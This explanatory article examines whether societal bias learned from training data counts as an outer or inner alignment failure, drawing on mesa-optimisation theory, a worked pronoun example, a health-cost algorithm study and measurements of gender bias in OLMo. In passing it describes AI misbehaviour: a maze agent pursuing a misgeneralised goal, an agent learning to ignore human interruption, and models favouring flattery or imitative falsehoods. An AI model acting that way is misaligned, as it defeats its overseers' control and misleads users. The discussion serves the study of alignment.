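# Is societal bias learned from training data an outer or an inner alignment failure?

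## Societal bias and the distinction between outer and inner alignment

Societal bias in an AI model is a systematic association or difference in treatment between social groups that people judge unjust, whether or not it matches the model's training data. For example, a language model may continue sentences about engineers with "he" and sentences about nurses with "she", and a hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men. Models learn such patterns from text, ratings and records that people produced, and developers rarely program them in.

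AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Its best-known terms divide failures into outer and inner. In an outer alignment failure, the designers trained the system towards the wrong objective. In an inner alignment failure, the objective was right but the system learned something else. Researchers disagree about which kind of failure societal bias learned from training data is, and some doubt that failures should be sorted this way at all. Part of the difficulty is that the two terms were developed to address concerns about goal-seeking agents, not stereotypes in text.

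### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the numbers to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Nearly every stage of training uses human words or judgements.

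Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training procedure then makes the token the author wrote a little more probable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including web crawls and academic PDFs, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally, in a shorter run, on long documents. For the larger model, all this took about 47 days, compared with about nine for everything afterwards. Nobody labels text on this scale. The text itself supplies the correct next token, so learning any regularity in how people write lowers the loss.

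Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a base model may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training, the later group of stages, turns the base model into an assistant.

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning. The loss stays the same as in pretraining, but the data now consist of requests paired with good answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people, to tune InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern.

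Next, developers collect preferences. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The standard loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, y₁ the chosen answer, y₂ the rejected one, r the score, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. Labellers' choices also reflect their habits, including a preference for long answers and flattery, and Lambert leaves open whether paid labellers follow their instructions or their own values.

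In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, E[r(x, y)] − β·D(π‖π₀), where D measures how far the current model π has drifted from the starting model π₀. A large β keeps the assistant close to π₀, and therefore preserves much of what it learned in pretraining.

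Training methods have multiplied since InstructGPT. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgments with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model with instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then verifiable rewards.

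People also write less of the post-training data than they used to. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one from a strong AI model at under a cent. Models now write most instruction data, but preference data is more mixed because the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Human judgement can also enter through written principles. In *Claude’s constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and behaviour that the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the document plays a crucial role in training them. Human associations can still arrive indirectly, because the models that write or grade training data learned from human text. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the human text in its training.

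### Societal bias and statistical bias

The word "bias" has several meanings in this literature. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between a sample or estimate and the population it should describe. When Lambert calls human preference data "low-bias" and AI feedback "high-bias", he means this kind of systematic error, not prejudice. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and it has nothing to do with social groups as such.

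Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, separate statistical from societal bias in data about people. Their main case is the risk score that a judge consults when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The data are statistically biased partly because developers can observe re-arrest only among people whom a judge released, so the sample leaves out everyone in detention. Re-arrest is also a poor measure of crime, because police arrest members of some groups more readily than others for the same conduct. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even if someone could measure crime perfectly, the data would be free of bias only in the statistical sense and not in the normative one, since crime rates also reflect unjust social structures, including how the law defines crime. They add that societal bias may call for changes in how people collect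 data, or may have no technical solution.

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use "historical bias" to mean the bias that remains even with perfect sampling and measurement. They describe it as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values that a model should carry. In 2018, women led 5% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that share, but people could still reasonably object to it. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Whether to make such a change depends on judgments about harm and about who gets to judge it, so greater accuracy cannot settle the question.

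The difference has practical consequences, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with an invented story of two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because the original sample had too few. Her colleague trains a model on job candidates and the ratings that human assessors gave them, and finds that it seldom predicts that a woman will be suitable. He collects many more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model learned from ratings that stood in for actual ability, and more ratings from the same assessors had the same bias. Suresh and Guttag classify the hiring case as measurement bias, but the same reasoning applies to historical bias. If the fault lies in how the labels are produced, a larger sample reproduces it.

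A text corpus can be compared with more than one population. It may be a perfect sample of what people write about engineers and still misrepresent the share of engineers who are men. Statistical bias must therefore be defined relative to a particular population. Societal bias does not depend on which population is chosen, although a corpus that exaggerates a real imbalance will often have both kinds of bias.

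### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the distinction between outer and inner alignment in the form that most later work starts from. They describe training as a search through possible settings of a network's numbers that keeps those scoring well on some criterion. They call this criterion the base objective. A plainer name is the training objective, meaning the loss or reward that training optimises, computed on the data actually used. The search may sometimes find a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans, using a criterion of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective.

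This leaves two possible gaps. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and the intended target, which is what the designers want the system to do. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the training objective.

Their toy example of the inner gap is an agent in a maze that is rewarded for reaching a door, where every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, the second agent will still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that, in general, we cannot distinguish two such agents by their behaviour in training, so the inductive biases of the training process determine which one we get.

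On a strict reading, the inner problem arises only for networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues compare other systems to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without optimising for anything. A stricter version of the vocabulary from 2020 keeps that restriction and uses "objective robustness" for the broader problem of any model whose behaviour departs from its training objective in new situations. Under its sharper test for outer alignment, an objective passes if every model that performed optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, would be trying to do what people want. Next-token prediction on ordinary text does badly on this test, since a perfect predictor of slanted writing reproduces the slant, and more of the same writing does not help. The result depends on where the unlimited data would come from, which the definition does not specify.

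A model need not search, as a mesa-optimiser does, to write "he" after "the engineer"; a stored association would be enough. If inner alignment covered only mesa-optimisers, it would exclude most stereotypes, and the dispute would be settled by definition. Writers on language models often use the term more broadly. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) first describes inner alignment as the question of whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it was given, and then cites the mesa-optimiser version as the more formal one. In the broad sense, outer alignment is the match between the training objective and the intended target, and inner alignment is the match between what the trained model pursues and the training objective. For a text predictor, what the model "pursues" can be just the pattern that its outputs reliably follow.

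### An example with engineers and pronouns

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences about an engineer whose gender is unclear from the context. Of these, 90 refer to the engineer as "he" and 10 as "she". The corpus is a fair sample of how people write, so it has no statistical bias relative to that writing. The designers want an assistant that assumes neither gender. Three models trained on this corpus assign "he" probabilities of 90%, 97% and 50%.

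If p is the probability of "he", the average loss over the corpus is L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). The slope is zero where 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), that is, at p = 0.9. The 90% model therefore reaches the lowest loss that any model can reach by giving one fixed probability, about 0.325. The 97% model scores 0.378, and the 50% model 0.693. Lower is better, so training ranks the model that the designers want last, well behind the one that exaggerates the stereotype. (A real assistant might write "they" or repeat "the engineer"; the even split stands in for all such ways of not assuming.)

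The 97% model shows bias amplification, meaning that it shows a larger difference between groups than its training data does. The 90% model is harder to classify because it did exactly what training rewarded.

### Three rules for classifying a failure

One rule for telling the two apart is to compare the intended target, the training objective and the model's behaviour to find where they diverge. In the essay *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo frames this in terms of reward. When a model behaves competently but undesirably in a new setting, the failure is outer if the original reward function would still score that behaviour highly, and inner if it would score it poorly. Ngo has reinforcement learning in mind. He allows that loss functions can take the place of rewards, but leaves open how far inner misalignment will appear outside reinforcement learning.

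By this rule the 90% model is an outer failure, since no fixed probability could have scored better. The 97% model is a mix of outer and inner failure, because the training objective explains a probability of 90% but the extra seven points go against it. The 50% model departs furthest from the training objective but does what the designers wanted. Ngo anticipates such cases and calls a failure inner only when the behaviour is undesirable, so this model counts as aligned.

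The weak point is that people can disagree about what the objectives were. A pretraining team may say it intended to build an accurate model of how people write. The 90% model meets that goal, so nothing has failed until somebody deploys it as an assistant.

One way to classify a failure is to check only the feedback on the training data. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model still behaves badly in new situations. This method doesn't require working out what reward a model would have received in situations that did not occur in training, and those hypothetical rewards had no influence on the model anyway. However, someone must still define bad feedback.

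In pretraining, the feedback on each sentence is the word that the author wrote. In the ninety sentences where that word was "he", it was the correct continuation, so no single item contains a mistake. The designers object to the proportion of "he", which is not a property of any one item. The feedback was therefore good if the standard is correct prediction. On that standard, an assistant that writes "he" about a user's unnamed engineer shows an inner failure, because it has carried a pattern into a setting where it does not belong. But if feedback is good only when it rewards what an assistant ought to do, the same ninety items are bad and the failure is outer. When the user's prompt looks just like a training sentence, so that the feedback was correct as prediction and the situation is not new, the rule classifies the failure as neither inner nor outer.

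Ngo also offers a version of the distinction based on whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases mainly caused the misbehaviour. He concedes that this is rough, because both contribute to everything a model does, and suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. If a few easily corrected data points had a big effect, the failure is clearly outer. If strong inductive biases push towards the misbehaviour, so that even large changes to the rewards barely help, it is inner.

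In the toy corpus, rewriting 40 of the 90 "he" sentences with "she" moves the loss-minimising probability of "he" to 50%. Forty sentences in a hundred are more than a few, but they are trivial to find and correct, which points to an outer failure. In a corpus of several trillion tokens, the model may also learn to link engineering with men from sentences that never mention an engineer, such as those about workshops, patents or somebody's father. A developer could balance every sentence containing the word "engineer" and find that the model still gives "he" a higher probability, because the learning method generalises from related words. The more of the bias that survives such a correction, the more of it is due to inductive bias, and the closer the same 90% comes to an inner failure.

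Bias absorbed from training data has four competing classifications. It may be a wrongly specified objective, where developers trained for text prediction or labellers' approval but wanted equal treatment. It may be accurate learning of a flawed target, where the model captured a real pattern and the fault lies with the society that produced it. It may be goal misgeneralisation, where a model trained on correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, such as writing the typical pronoun instead of the one the context supports. Or it may be a failure that doesn't fit the distinction between outer and inner alignment, for instance because a single bias took shape across several training stages, each with its own objective and human data.

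## Bias as a wrongly specified objective

The argument for calling bias learned from training data an outer failure is that developers want a system that treats social groups fairly, but they train it to predict what people write, and people often write unfairly. A model that does well on that objective copies the unfairness.

### Why text prediction copies bias

In the engineer example, training favours the 90% model over the even-handed one. Nothing in that result depends on the number 90. With p for the share of "he" in the corpus and q for the probability that the model gives to "he", the expected loss is

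L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

This is the sum of two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus, the uncertainty about the next word that even a perfect predictor would have, and it does not depend on the model. D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q when the true share is p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so a model can lower its loss only by matching the corpus more closely. For the even-handed model in the example, the extra loss is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats per pronoun (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms).

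The same result follows from the individual training updates. A network computes q from an unbounded score z, with q = σ(z). Each sentence containing "he" pushes z up by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each sentence containing "she" pushes it down by an amount proportional to q. The average push over the corpus is 0.9(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0.9 − q. A model that starts out even-handed, at q = 0.5, therefore gets an upward push of 0.4, which shrinks to zero as q approaches 0.9. Above 0.9, the push is downward. Training on this corpus therefore works against both exaggerating the stereotype and dropping it.

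A real model's probabilities vary with context, and the calculation applies separately to each context the model can distinguish. If writers use "he" for 90% of engineers and 20% of nurses, a model minimizes its loss by copying both figures. The algebra doesn't show whether trained models get close to this optimum, so that has to be tested.

Post-training could remove the bias, but only if its own objective favours removal. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak derives the best possible policy for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. It is

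π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r is the reward, β the strength of the penalty and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reward model scores "he" and "she" equally. The exponential term then cancels, and the assistant goes on writing "he" 90% of the time. To reach an even split, the reward for "she" would have to exceed the reward for "he" by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. So a reward that is merely neutral between the groups leaves the stereotype where it was, and a reward model that had itself picked up the stereotype would strengthen it.

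Without the penalty, the expected reward is q·r(he) + (1 − q)·r(she). This is linear in q, so its maximum is at one extreme unless the two rewards are exactly equal. Even the slightest preference for "he" among labellers would move the optimum to 100% "he". If the rewards are equal, every split scores the same, so the objective does not favour an even one. Korbak calls the general problem distribution collapse and treats it as a flaw in the objective, separate from any error in the reward, since it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Equal treatment is often a property of many answers taken together, which a reward that scores each answer separately cannot express. A developer can avoid this for pronouns by rewarding "they", but not when a model has to choose the sex of a surgeon in a story.

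### How Korbak and Kenton classify biased text

Korbak more or less explicitly treats social bias as an outer alignment failure. He uses "alignment" for the problem of specifying an objective that represents what the designers want, and notes that this resembles outer alignment. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating text, including internet text that people would rather it did not imitate. He argues that the pretraining objective is misaligned unless someone can guarantee that the training text shows how an assistant should behave. He lists social bias among the most important resulting failures, along with offensive language, privacy violations and falsehoods. He treats goal misgeneralisation as a separate threat, which his thesis does not cover.

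Korbak's account of where social bias comes from fits the classification less well. He points to crawling methods, unequal participation online and moderation practices, which give some viewpoints a larger share of internet text than they have among the general population. This is statistical bias, which a developer could in principle fix by sampling better, without changing the loss function. The derivation above doesn't depend on it either, because a perfectly representative corpus with a 90/10 split produces the same stereotype. The case for an outer failure is therefore stronger than Korbak's explanation makes it seem.

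In his definition, "human preferences" means the preferences of the system's designers, and he deliberately sets aside how to choose a fair target. If a company's designers never minded the stereotype, then nothing is misaligned under this definition, even if the people stereotyped object.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, reach a similar classification by another route. They call any mistake a designer makes in implementing a task "misspecification", a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer built. They divide it into three kinds:

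- Data misspecification: learning from the data does not lead to what people want.
- Training-process misspecification: the design of training causes the trouble, whatever the data contain. In one of their examples, two reinforcement learning algorithms differ in whether the resulting agent learns to ignore the possibility that a human will interrupt it.
- Misspecification under distributional shift: the designer did not settle what the system should do in situations unlike those in training. Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, giving nonsense answers to nonsense questions.

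Kenton and colleagues classify biased web text as misspecified training data. The text supplies its own labels, so any bias in the text is also in the labels. They attribute the mistake to scale, because collecting and auditing such a large corpus would be expensive, so designers use an existing one that may not contain quite what they want the model to predict. Filtering only partly helps. GPT-3's developers used a classifier to judge how closely web pages resembled a curated collection called WebText, but there was evidence of bias in WebText too. Kenton and colleagues also attribute the discriminatory output already seen from existing models, including phrases that imply a doctor is male more often than female, to misspecified data.

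The paper's term "misspecification" covers more than outer failure. Its third kind, distributional shift, includes much of what other writers call inner failure, such as models that fit the training data well but fail elsewhere because of unsuitable inductive biases, and the paper refers readers to inner alignment at that point. The evidence for an outer reading is therefore that the paper classifies bias under data rather than under distributional shift.

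### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

This is hard to check with web text, because no corpus records what its authors should have written. Medical records are better for this because they can contain both the quantity that developers trained on and something close to the quantity they cared about.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those above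 the 55th.

The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The simulation had the benefit of hindsight, since it used the illnesses patients turned out to have.)

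The reason was that the developers had used a patient's total medical costs in the following year as the training label, in place of medical need. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to Black patients' dealings with the health-care system, including their distrust of it and doctors' perceptions of them. Because of this gap in costs, an accurate cost forecast has to understate Black patients' needs.

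The researchers then changed only the label. They trained three new models on the same patients, again without race as an input, and looked at which patients ranked in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

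The last column shows the same pattern as the engineer example. The model that finds the most sick Black patients is the worst of the three when judged on cost, the original objective, so a developer who compared the models only on cost would have discarded it.

Human review did not make up for the wrong label. Doctors had the final say on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

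The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. It counted 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with equal scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new index still included cost, so the label may explain some of the remaining 16%, but the experiment did not separate its effect from other causes.

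This is a very clear outer failure. The algorithm was good at what its developers trained it to do, a far larger set of patients showed the same gap, and a different target removed most of it. It also meets Ngo's tests for an outer failure, because the original objective would score the bad behaviour highly and better training signals would have prevented it.

### Whether the data belong to the objective

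To make this repair, however, developers had to change the labels, which are data. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the procedure for fitting the model could stay the same. In the engineer example, too, an evenly split corpus would give q = 0.5 under the same loss. It seems odd to blame the objective when only the data differ.

Hubinger's definition of outer alignment assumes unlimited data and concerns only the objective function, not the training process, so it seems to invite the reply that the mix of training data does not matter. A commenter on Wentworth's 2020 essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* defended the definition this way for supervised learning, arguing that a perfect model has to be right on every item. Wentworth answered that this holds only if identical inputs always carry the same label. His example is a scan that does not contain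 enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. With enough patients, the same image will appear sometimes with cancer and sometimes without, and the best prediction depends on how often each occurs.

The same opening words about an engineer continue with "he" in one document and "she" in another, so no prediction is right every time. The loss −ln q has a definite optimum only once the proportions of the two pronouns are specified. For a text predictor, a loss function therefore doesn't define an objective without data.

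The distinction between loss and data is also less clear than it looks, because the same correction can be made through either. Suppose one developer leaves the corpus alone but changes the formula so that each of the ten "she" sentences counts nine times. The total loss becomes −90 ln q − 90 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. If another developer keeps the formula but includes each "she" sentence nine times in the corpus, the total loss is identical. It would be strange to say that only the first developer had corrected the objective.

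Wentworth goes much further. For him, outer alignment requires that performance in training be a good proxy for performance in deployment, for every system that training might produce. In his evolutionary analogy, wanting birth control did not reduce reproduction in the ancestral environment, where it was unavailable, but it does today. He calls this an outer failure because success in the old environment was a poor proxy for success in the new one. On this view, if a model is optimal in training and still behaves badly, the objective permitted the behaviour, so inner failures can arise only through incomplete optimisation.

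On this reading, the 90% model is clearly an outer failure, but so is nearly every other failure. Ngo objected that training never matches deployment exactly, so any problem developers had not seen in training would count as outer. Problems they had seen would also count, since the training data evidently contained too few examples to remove them. Another commenter gave an extreme example in which every training input is tagged with a 0 and every deployment input with a 1. A model could then behave well on inputs tagged 0 and badly on those tagged 1, and the tag alone would make this an outer failure.

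Wentworth replied that training and deployment don't have to be identical, and that developers need methods robust to the kinds of change they care about. In a later update, he accepted that his critics' definitions divide the subject sensibly, though he found the names misleading. In the revised version, outer alignment, the absence of generalisation error, and full optimisation together guarantee alignment.

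The critics are right about the wide reading, because if every failure counts as outer, calling societal bias outer doesn't help a developer find its cause. But they object to the requirement about deployment, which one can drop while still counting the training data. A commenter in the same discussion proposed asking only whether the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, leaving deployment to robustness or inner alignment. A contributor to the forum thread *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?* draws a similar line, placing the loss function and environment on the outer side and the architecture, inductive biases and optimisation procedure on the inner side.

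This middle reading matches the definition of a training objective as the loss computed on the data actually used, and under it some failures are still inner. The agent that learns to seek red things instead of doors is an inner failure because its rewards in the training mazes were correct. The 90% model is an outer failure because the model with the lowest loss on the training corpus has the proportion the designers object to, even before it is moved to a new setting.

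The choice is still partly a matter of convention. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends stating how one divides responsibility between the reward function and the training process. If a developer holds the data team responsible for supplying balanced text, an assistant that uses pronouns stereotypically is an outer failure. If another developer supplies ordinary text plus a few examples of fair answers, and expects the learning method to generalize from them, the same behavior looks like a failure of training.

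If the training data counts as part of the objective, the developers of the 90% model made their mistake in choosing whose writing to predict, not in choosing prediction. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* points out that imitating a person amounts to predicting what that person would do and then doing it. If prediction itself were the wrong objective, imitating a wise and careful person would be wrong too. But a perfect predictor of writers who never assume an engineer's sex would not assume it either.

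## Bias as accurate learning from an unjust society

Training a model to predict particular people's writing is a mistake only if the developers wanted something other than what those people write. Some developers want an accurate model of human text or human decisions, and get one. The model's behaviour then matches both the training objective and what the developers intended, so there is neither an outer nor an inner alignment failure. If the outputs are unjust, the injustice comes from the society that the model learned from.

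Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) give an early and strong version of this view in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They use "bias" for any prior information, which an intelligent system needs, and "prejudice" for the part of it that does harm. The harmful part can't be identified from the statistics of a text. We should therefore expect an unbiased algorithm to learn prejudice from human writing along with everything else, and no purely algorithmic procedure can remove it, because someone has to know which regularities hurt people.

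### What the designers wanted

Whether the 90% model from the engineer example has failed depends on who is using it, and for what.

Suppose a linguist trains the model to measure how people write about engineers. The 90% figure is then the finding. A model that gave 50% would be inaccurate, and "correcting" the 90% to 50% would hide the imbalance the linguist is trying to document.

Now suppose a careers service puts the same model into a chatbot for school leavers. A girl asks what an engineer does all day, and the answer assumes the engineer is a man, describing "his" meetings and "his" colleagues. The careers service wants advice that suits whoever asks. The bias would be an outer failure if the service had trained the model for this purpose, but if it borrowed the linguist's model, it just chose the wrong tool. Companies that pretrain a language model to sell an assistant are like a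 careers service that trained its own model, so they can rarely say that a faithful copy of human text was all they wanted.

A third possibility is that the designers' own standard is biased. Suppose an employer trains a model on a hiring manager's past decisions because he considers her a good judge. Both of them favour men, so he is satisfied when he reviews the model's choices. On Korbak's definition, which ties alignment to the designers' preferences, this model is aligned, and the rejected women have a complaint against the employer. One could still call it an outer failure by measuring the model against what the employer ought to want instead of what he wants. That use of the term is coherent, but the dispute is then about the ethics of hiring and would be the same if he hadn't used a model.

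### Evidence that models copy what people write

All of this assumes that models do learn accurately. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested an older technology, word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises the contexts in which a word occurs, so words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The researchers took a standard set called GloVe, trained on web text, and adapted the Implicit Association Test to it. In the human test, psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories, and they interpret a faster pairing as a mental link. For vectors, similarity replaces speed. Each word w gets a score

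s(w) = (average similarity of w to pleasant words) − (average similarity of w to unpleasant words),

and the effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the words in both groups. It cannot exceed 2.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
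| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The effects in the two columns agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable because one column reflects variation among people and the other variation among words. The researchers also used names from a field experiment in which economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with European American names received 50% more interview offers. The vectors for the same names differed in pleasantness with an effect size of 1.50, although closeness to words like "love" and "peace" is only a rough proxy for getting a job interview.

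These experiments compare vectors with human associations without examining the text the vectors were learned from. They show that ordinary writing contains enough information to reproduce those associations. Researchers need access to both a model and its training text to find out whether the model copies the proportions in that text.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied both OLMo 7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, and Dolma, the public corpus it learned from. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then gave the model 23 prompts per occupation, some neutral ("On a typical day, the [occupation] ..."), some flattering and some unflattering. They gave the same prompts to two later versions of the model, one with instruction tuning ("SFT")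 and one with direct preference optimisation on top ("Instruct"). They collected 50 responses per prompt with each of four ways of sampling words, for a total of over 3 million responses across the three models. They counted a response as male or female only if all its gendered words were the same gender.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the corpus, with "homemaker" furthest at 84.8%. The models differed from the corpus as follows.

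| | Women's share compared with the corpus | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | – | 25 points |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | 8.5 points lower | 35 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 10.5 points higher | 21 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 27.1 points higher | 25 points |

The base model's figures correlated strongly with the corpus's across occupations, as one would expect if it had learned accurately. But in most sectors women's share was even lower in the model than in the corpus, by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry and 12.6 among healthcare practitioners. Taken at face value, this is bias amplification, so accurate learning explains the pattern across occupations but not the full size of the bias.

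Some of the excess may come from leaving mixed responses out of the count. Suppose that 70% of the gendered words near an occupation are male, and that a model reproduces this share exactly. If a response contains two such words, chosen independently, both are male 49% of the time and both are female 9% of the time. Once the mixed responses are excluded, 84% of the rest are male, so the model appears to exaggerate a share it has copied exactly. Real responses usually follow one person, so their gendered words mostly agree and the distortion is smaller, but it still adds to the excess.

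Copying the corpus cannot explain the two later versions, which mention women more often than Dolma does. The instruction-tuning data still leaned male, by 61% to 39%. In the preference data, the rejected answers leaned further towards men than the accepted ones, with average imbalances of 20.4% and 12.8%. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model away from stereotypes. This would explain how training on pairs can carry a model past the proportions found in either half of the data. Some of the old pattern survived: Instruct raised women's share by 50.9 points in architecture and engineering but by only 7.1 in installation and repair. (The base model had to complete sentences while the others answered questions, so the comparison between them is not perfectly clean.)

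### Accurate about what

Women also appear less often in Dolma than in the American workforce, so a model that reproduced Dolma perfectly would be a poor guide to who does which job. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) give a general account of this problem in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*. They argue that every language model represents a variety of language, meaning a population of texts defined by who produced them, in what setting and when. A corpus is a sample from such a population and may represent it poorly, as a handful of British emails and conversations would represent British English. They think many problems arise because the variety that developers effectively want differs from the one that their corpus represents.

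Society may be responsible for only part of the stereotyping a model learns. If a company wants a model of contemporary English and trains on whatever its web crawler collects, some of the stereotyping may be statistical bias from an unrepresentative sample. Only the part that would remain with a representative sample comes from the society itself. Grieve and colleagues expect representative corpora to reduce stereotyping, but their argument is conceptual and illustrated with hypothetical models.

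A model can also learn an association from a corpus in which nobody has written a prejudiced sentence. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took sentences from over 3 million English documents in Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pretraining corpora, and classified how each one portrayed the group it mentioned. Words such as "terrorist" and "bomb" were associated with negative portrayals of Arabs. But among racial and ethnic groups, white people stood out for negative portrayals, at over 20% of mentions, often next to words such as "supremacist" and "racists". One of the sentences is a news report of an assault by three white men who made racist comments. Such a report may be entirely true, but newspapers cover assaults more readily than everyday life, so even a corpus of true reports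 would link the groups it mentions with violence. The researchers did not train a language model on these sentences, so their figures describe the text rather than what a model would learn from it. The portrayal labels also come from a classifier trained on another language model's judgements.

### Whether better prediction brings more bias

If bias comes from accurate learning, a model should become more biased as it becomes a better predictor. This idea comes from research on false statements. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a language model says something untrue. The model may not have learned its training data well enough, as when GPT-3 answered 14,812 for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Or the falsehood may be a likely continuation in the training data, in which case the training objective rewards it. The paper calls this an imitative falsehood.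 Larger models generally predict text better, so they should make fewer arithmetic errors and produce more imitative falsehoods.

TruthfulQA (2021) tests language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. The biggest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

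The researchers had selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the results might reflect quirks of that model rather than imitation. Two findings count against this. Larger models did better on control questions with the same form but no misconception, and the trend also appeared in other model families, which played no part in the selection.

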